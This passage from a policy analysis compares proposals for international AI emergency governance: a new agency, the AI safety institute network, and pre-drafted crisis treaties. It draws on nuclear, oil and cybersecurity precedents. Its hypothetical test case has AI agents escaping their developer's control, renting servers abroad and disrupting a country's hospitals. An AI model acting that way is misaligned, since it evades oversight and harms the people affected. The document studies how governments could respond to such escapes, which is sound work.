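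China has supported a central role for the UN in governing AI and called for cooperation in emergencies. Since July 2025 it has also promoted its own new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. But it did not sign the Paris Call, or the Call for Control when that was launched. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

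An emergency agreement could avoid much of that objection, since responders can share server addresses and study an agent's behaviour without taking its weights. Both governments might therefore accept warnings and technical help more readily than international testing. If negotiators combine emergency response and testing in one treaty, a dispute over inspections could block the emergency provisions too.

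### A new agency or a larger network

Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for a coalition of states, scientists, civil society groups and companies to start an International Artificial Intelligence Agency without waiting for the United States or China. They consider both countries indispensable in the long run, but say other countries with AI expertise, such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore, could provide the early momentum.

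Chesterman and Hall argue that AI is developing faster than governments can write laws, that national rules are diverging, and that companies ask for trust while resisting outside scrutiny. They also worry that most countries will import rules they had no say in making. Both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, which may incline them towards a UN solution, but their last point is hard to rebut, since D had no influence over the rules that A's developer was following when the agents escaped.

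The agency Chesterman and Hall propose would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments train regulators, and host confidential discussions of risk. It would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall don't mention an emergency team or any power over servers, so governments would have to add both.

Chatham House proposes starting with the existing network of AI safety institutes, though it accepts that a formal international organisation for crises may become feasible later. Using the network would be quicker than founding an agency, but it would leave out most countries at first.

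The two proposals are compatible. Chesterman and Hall would build their agency on the institute network, which they say needs a global home. The network could supply engineers for the test case within months if governments agreed, but B and C would still need a legal commitment to act on what the engineers found, which a coalition treaty could provide.

Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have large data-centre industries and signed the Call for Control. If they promised one another to isolate servers when there was good evidence that they were dangerous, escaped agents would have fewer places to go. The agents could still rent machines in the United States, which has more AI computing power than any other country.

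A coalition of states could borrow a decision rule from the OECD's work against bribery. According to an IPS Journal article, the group that monitors the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention approves its country reports by "consensus minus one", which keeps a country from blocking a report on itself. The rule would work in a small coalition but could fail in a large one, because the country concerned would need only one ally to block a decision.

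The IPS Journal article argues that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, works well because its members send officials with similar jobs, and that governments have no standard equivalent for AI. One country might send a telecoms regulator and another a diplomat, and perhaps neither could order a hosting company to disconnect a server. The coalition's treaty should require each member to choose a representative with the authority to give that order.

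### Drafting an agreement before a crisis

Chatham House doubts that governments will accept binding rules in normal times, so it proposes that they draft agreements now and keep them ready for a crisis. It reasons that a crisis can weaken opposition, but only until attention moves elsewhere. If officials start drafting only after the crisis begins, they may still be arguing over definitions when ministers lose interest.

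Chatham House sets three conditions for a draft of this kind:

- States should settle its scope and purpose in advance, including the main duties, the wording and, in general terms, how to handle breaches.
- It should consist of separate parts, so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis and amend them later.
- Governments should be ready to carry it out through enforcement systems that already exist, with new ones where necessary.

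In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States had a complete draft years before other countries were ready to accept one. This shows that a draft can still be useful years after it is written, but it is weak evidence about emergencies, because no sudden disaster produced the amendment and governments discussed proposals for about seven years before adopting it.

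The nuclear conventions are better evidence. The IAEA's guidelines had attracted little attention before Chernobyl, but without them the experts who drafted the conventions would probably have taken longer or produced vaguer texts.

Wilkinson and colleagues warn that without preparation, a crisis may still produce rules, but badly designed ones. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments strengthened bank regulation, but poorer countries had little influence over the new rules even though the crisis had hurt them too. D could have the same experience with AI. A draft written before a crisis would give D's diplomats time to find allies and ask for technical advice.

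The IEA's oil-sharing plan had a different fault. Its founders designed it for a large, sudden cut in supplies like the one they had just experienced. In 1979 the Iranian revolution caused a smaller shortage, below the plan's 7% trigger, so the plan stayed unused even though oil prices more than doubled.

Drafting a treaty early doesn't keep it from becoming outdated and could make the problem worse. An AI treaty written in 2022 might have concentrated on chatbots and left out agents that rent their own servers. The fixed part of a draft should therefore cover matters that change slowly, such as who calls whom, who pays and what legal protection responders have. Technical definitions should go in an annex that members review every year. Changes to the annex would bind all members except those that opt out, as under the international rules for health emergencies.

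Chatham House would also let negotiators postpone the most contentious questions, including enforcement, how to share costs and how much sovereignty states give up. This makes it easier to begin drafting. But A would fight hardest over these questions, and leaving them blank would force governments to negotiate them while D's hospitals were failing. Drafters could instead prepare two or three complete versions of each disputed clause, such as one budget based on the UN's regular scale and another with a lower ceiling. Ministers could then choose a finished text, which would be much faster than writing a new one.

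A crisis may not create enough support either. Wilkinson and colleagues think broad agreement is most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers in similar ways, as the financial crisis did, whereas the crisis in the test case hurts D. A more realistic comparison is WannaCry, malicious software that spread in May 2017 and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted hospitals across England and cost the National Health Service £92 million. Governments then strengthened their national cybersecurity agencies and became clearer about what behaviour they considered unacceptable, but they did not create an international emergency body.

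A draft held back until a disaster is large enough to persuade A could therefore go unused through several smaller ones. It would be more useful if a few host countries could sign it at once and apply it provisionally, as the IEA's founders did with their treaty, while leaving it open to others. Chatham House suggests the UN's Global Dialogue on AI for informal talks on such texts, and a small group of governments could bring a working draft to the Dialogue's 2027 session.
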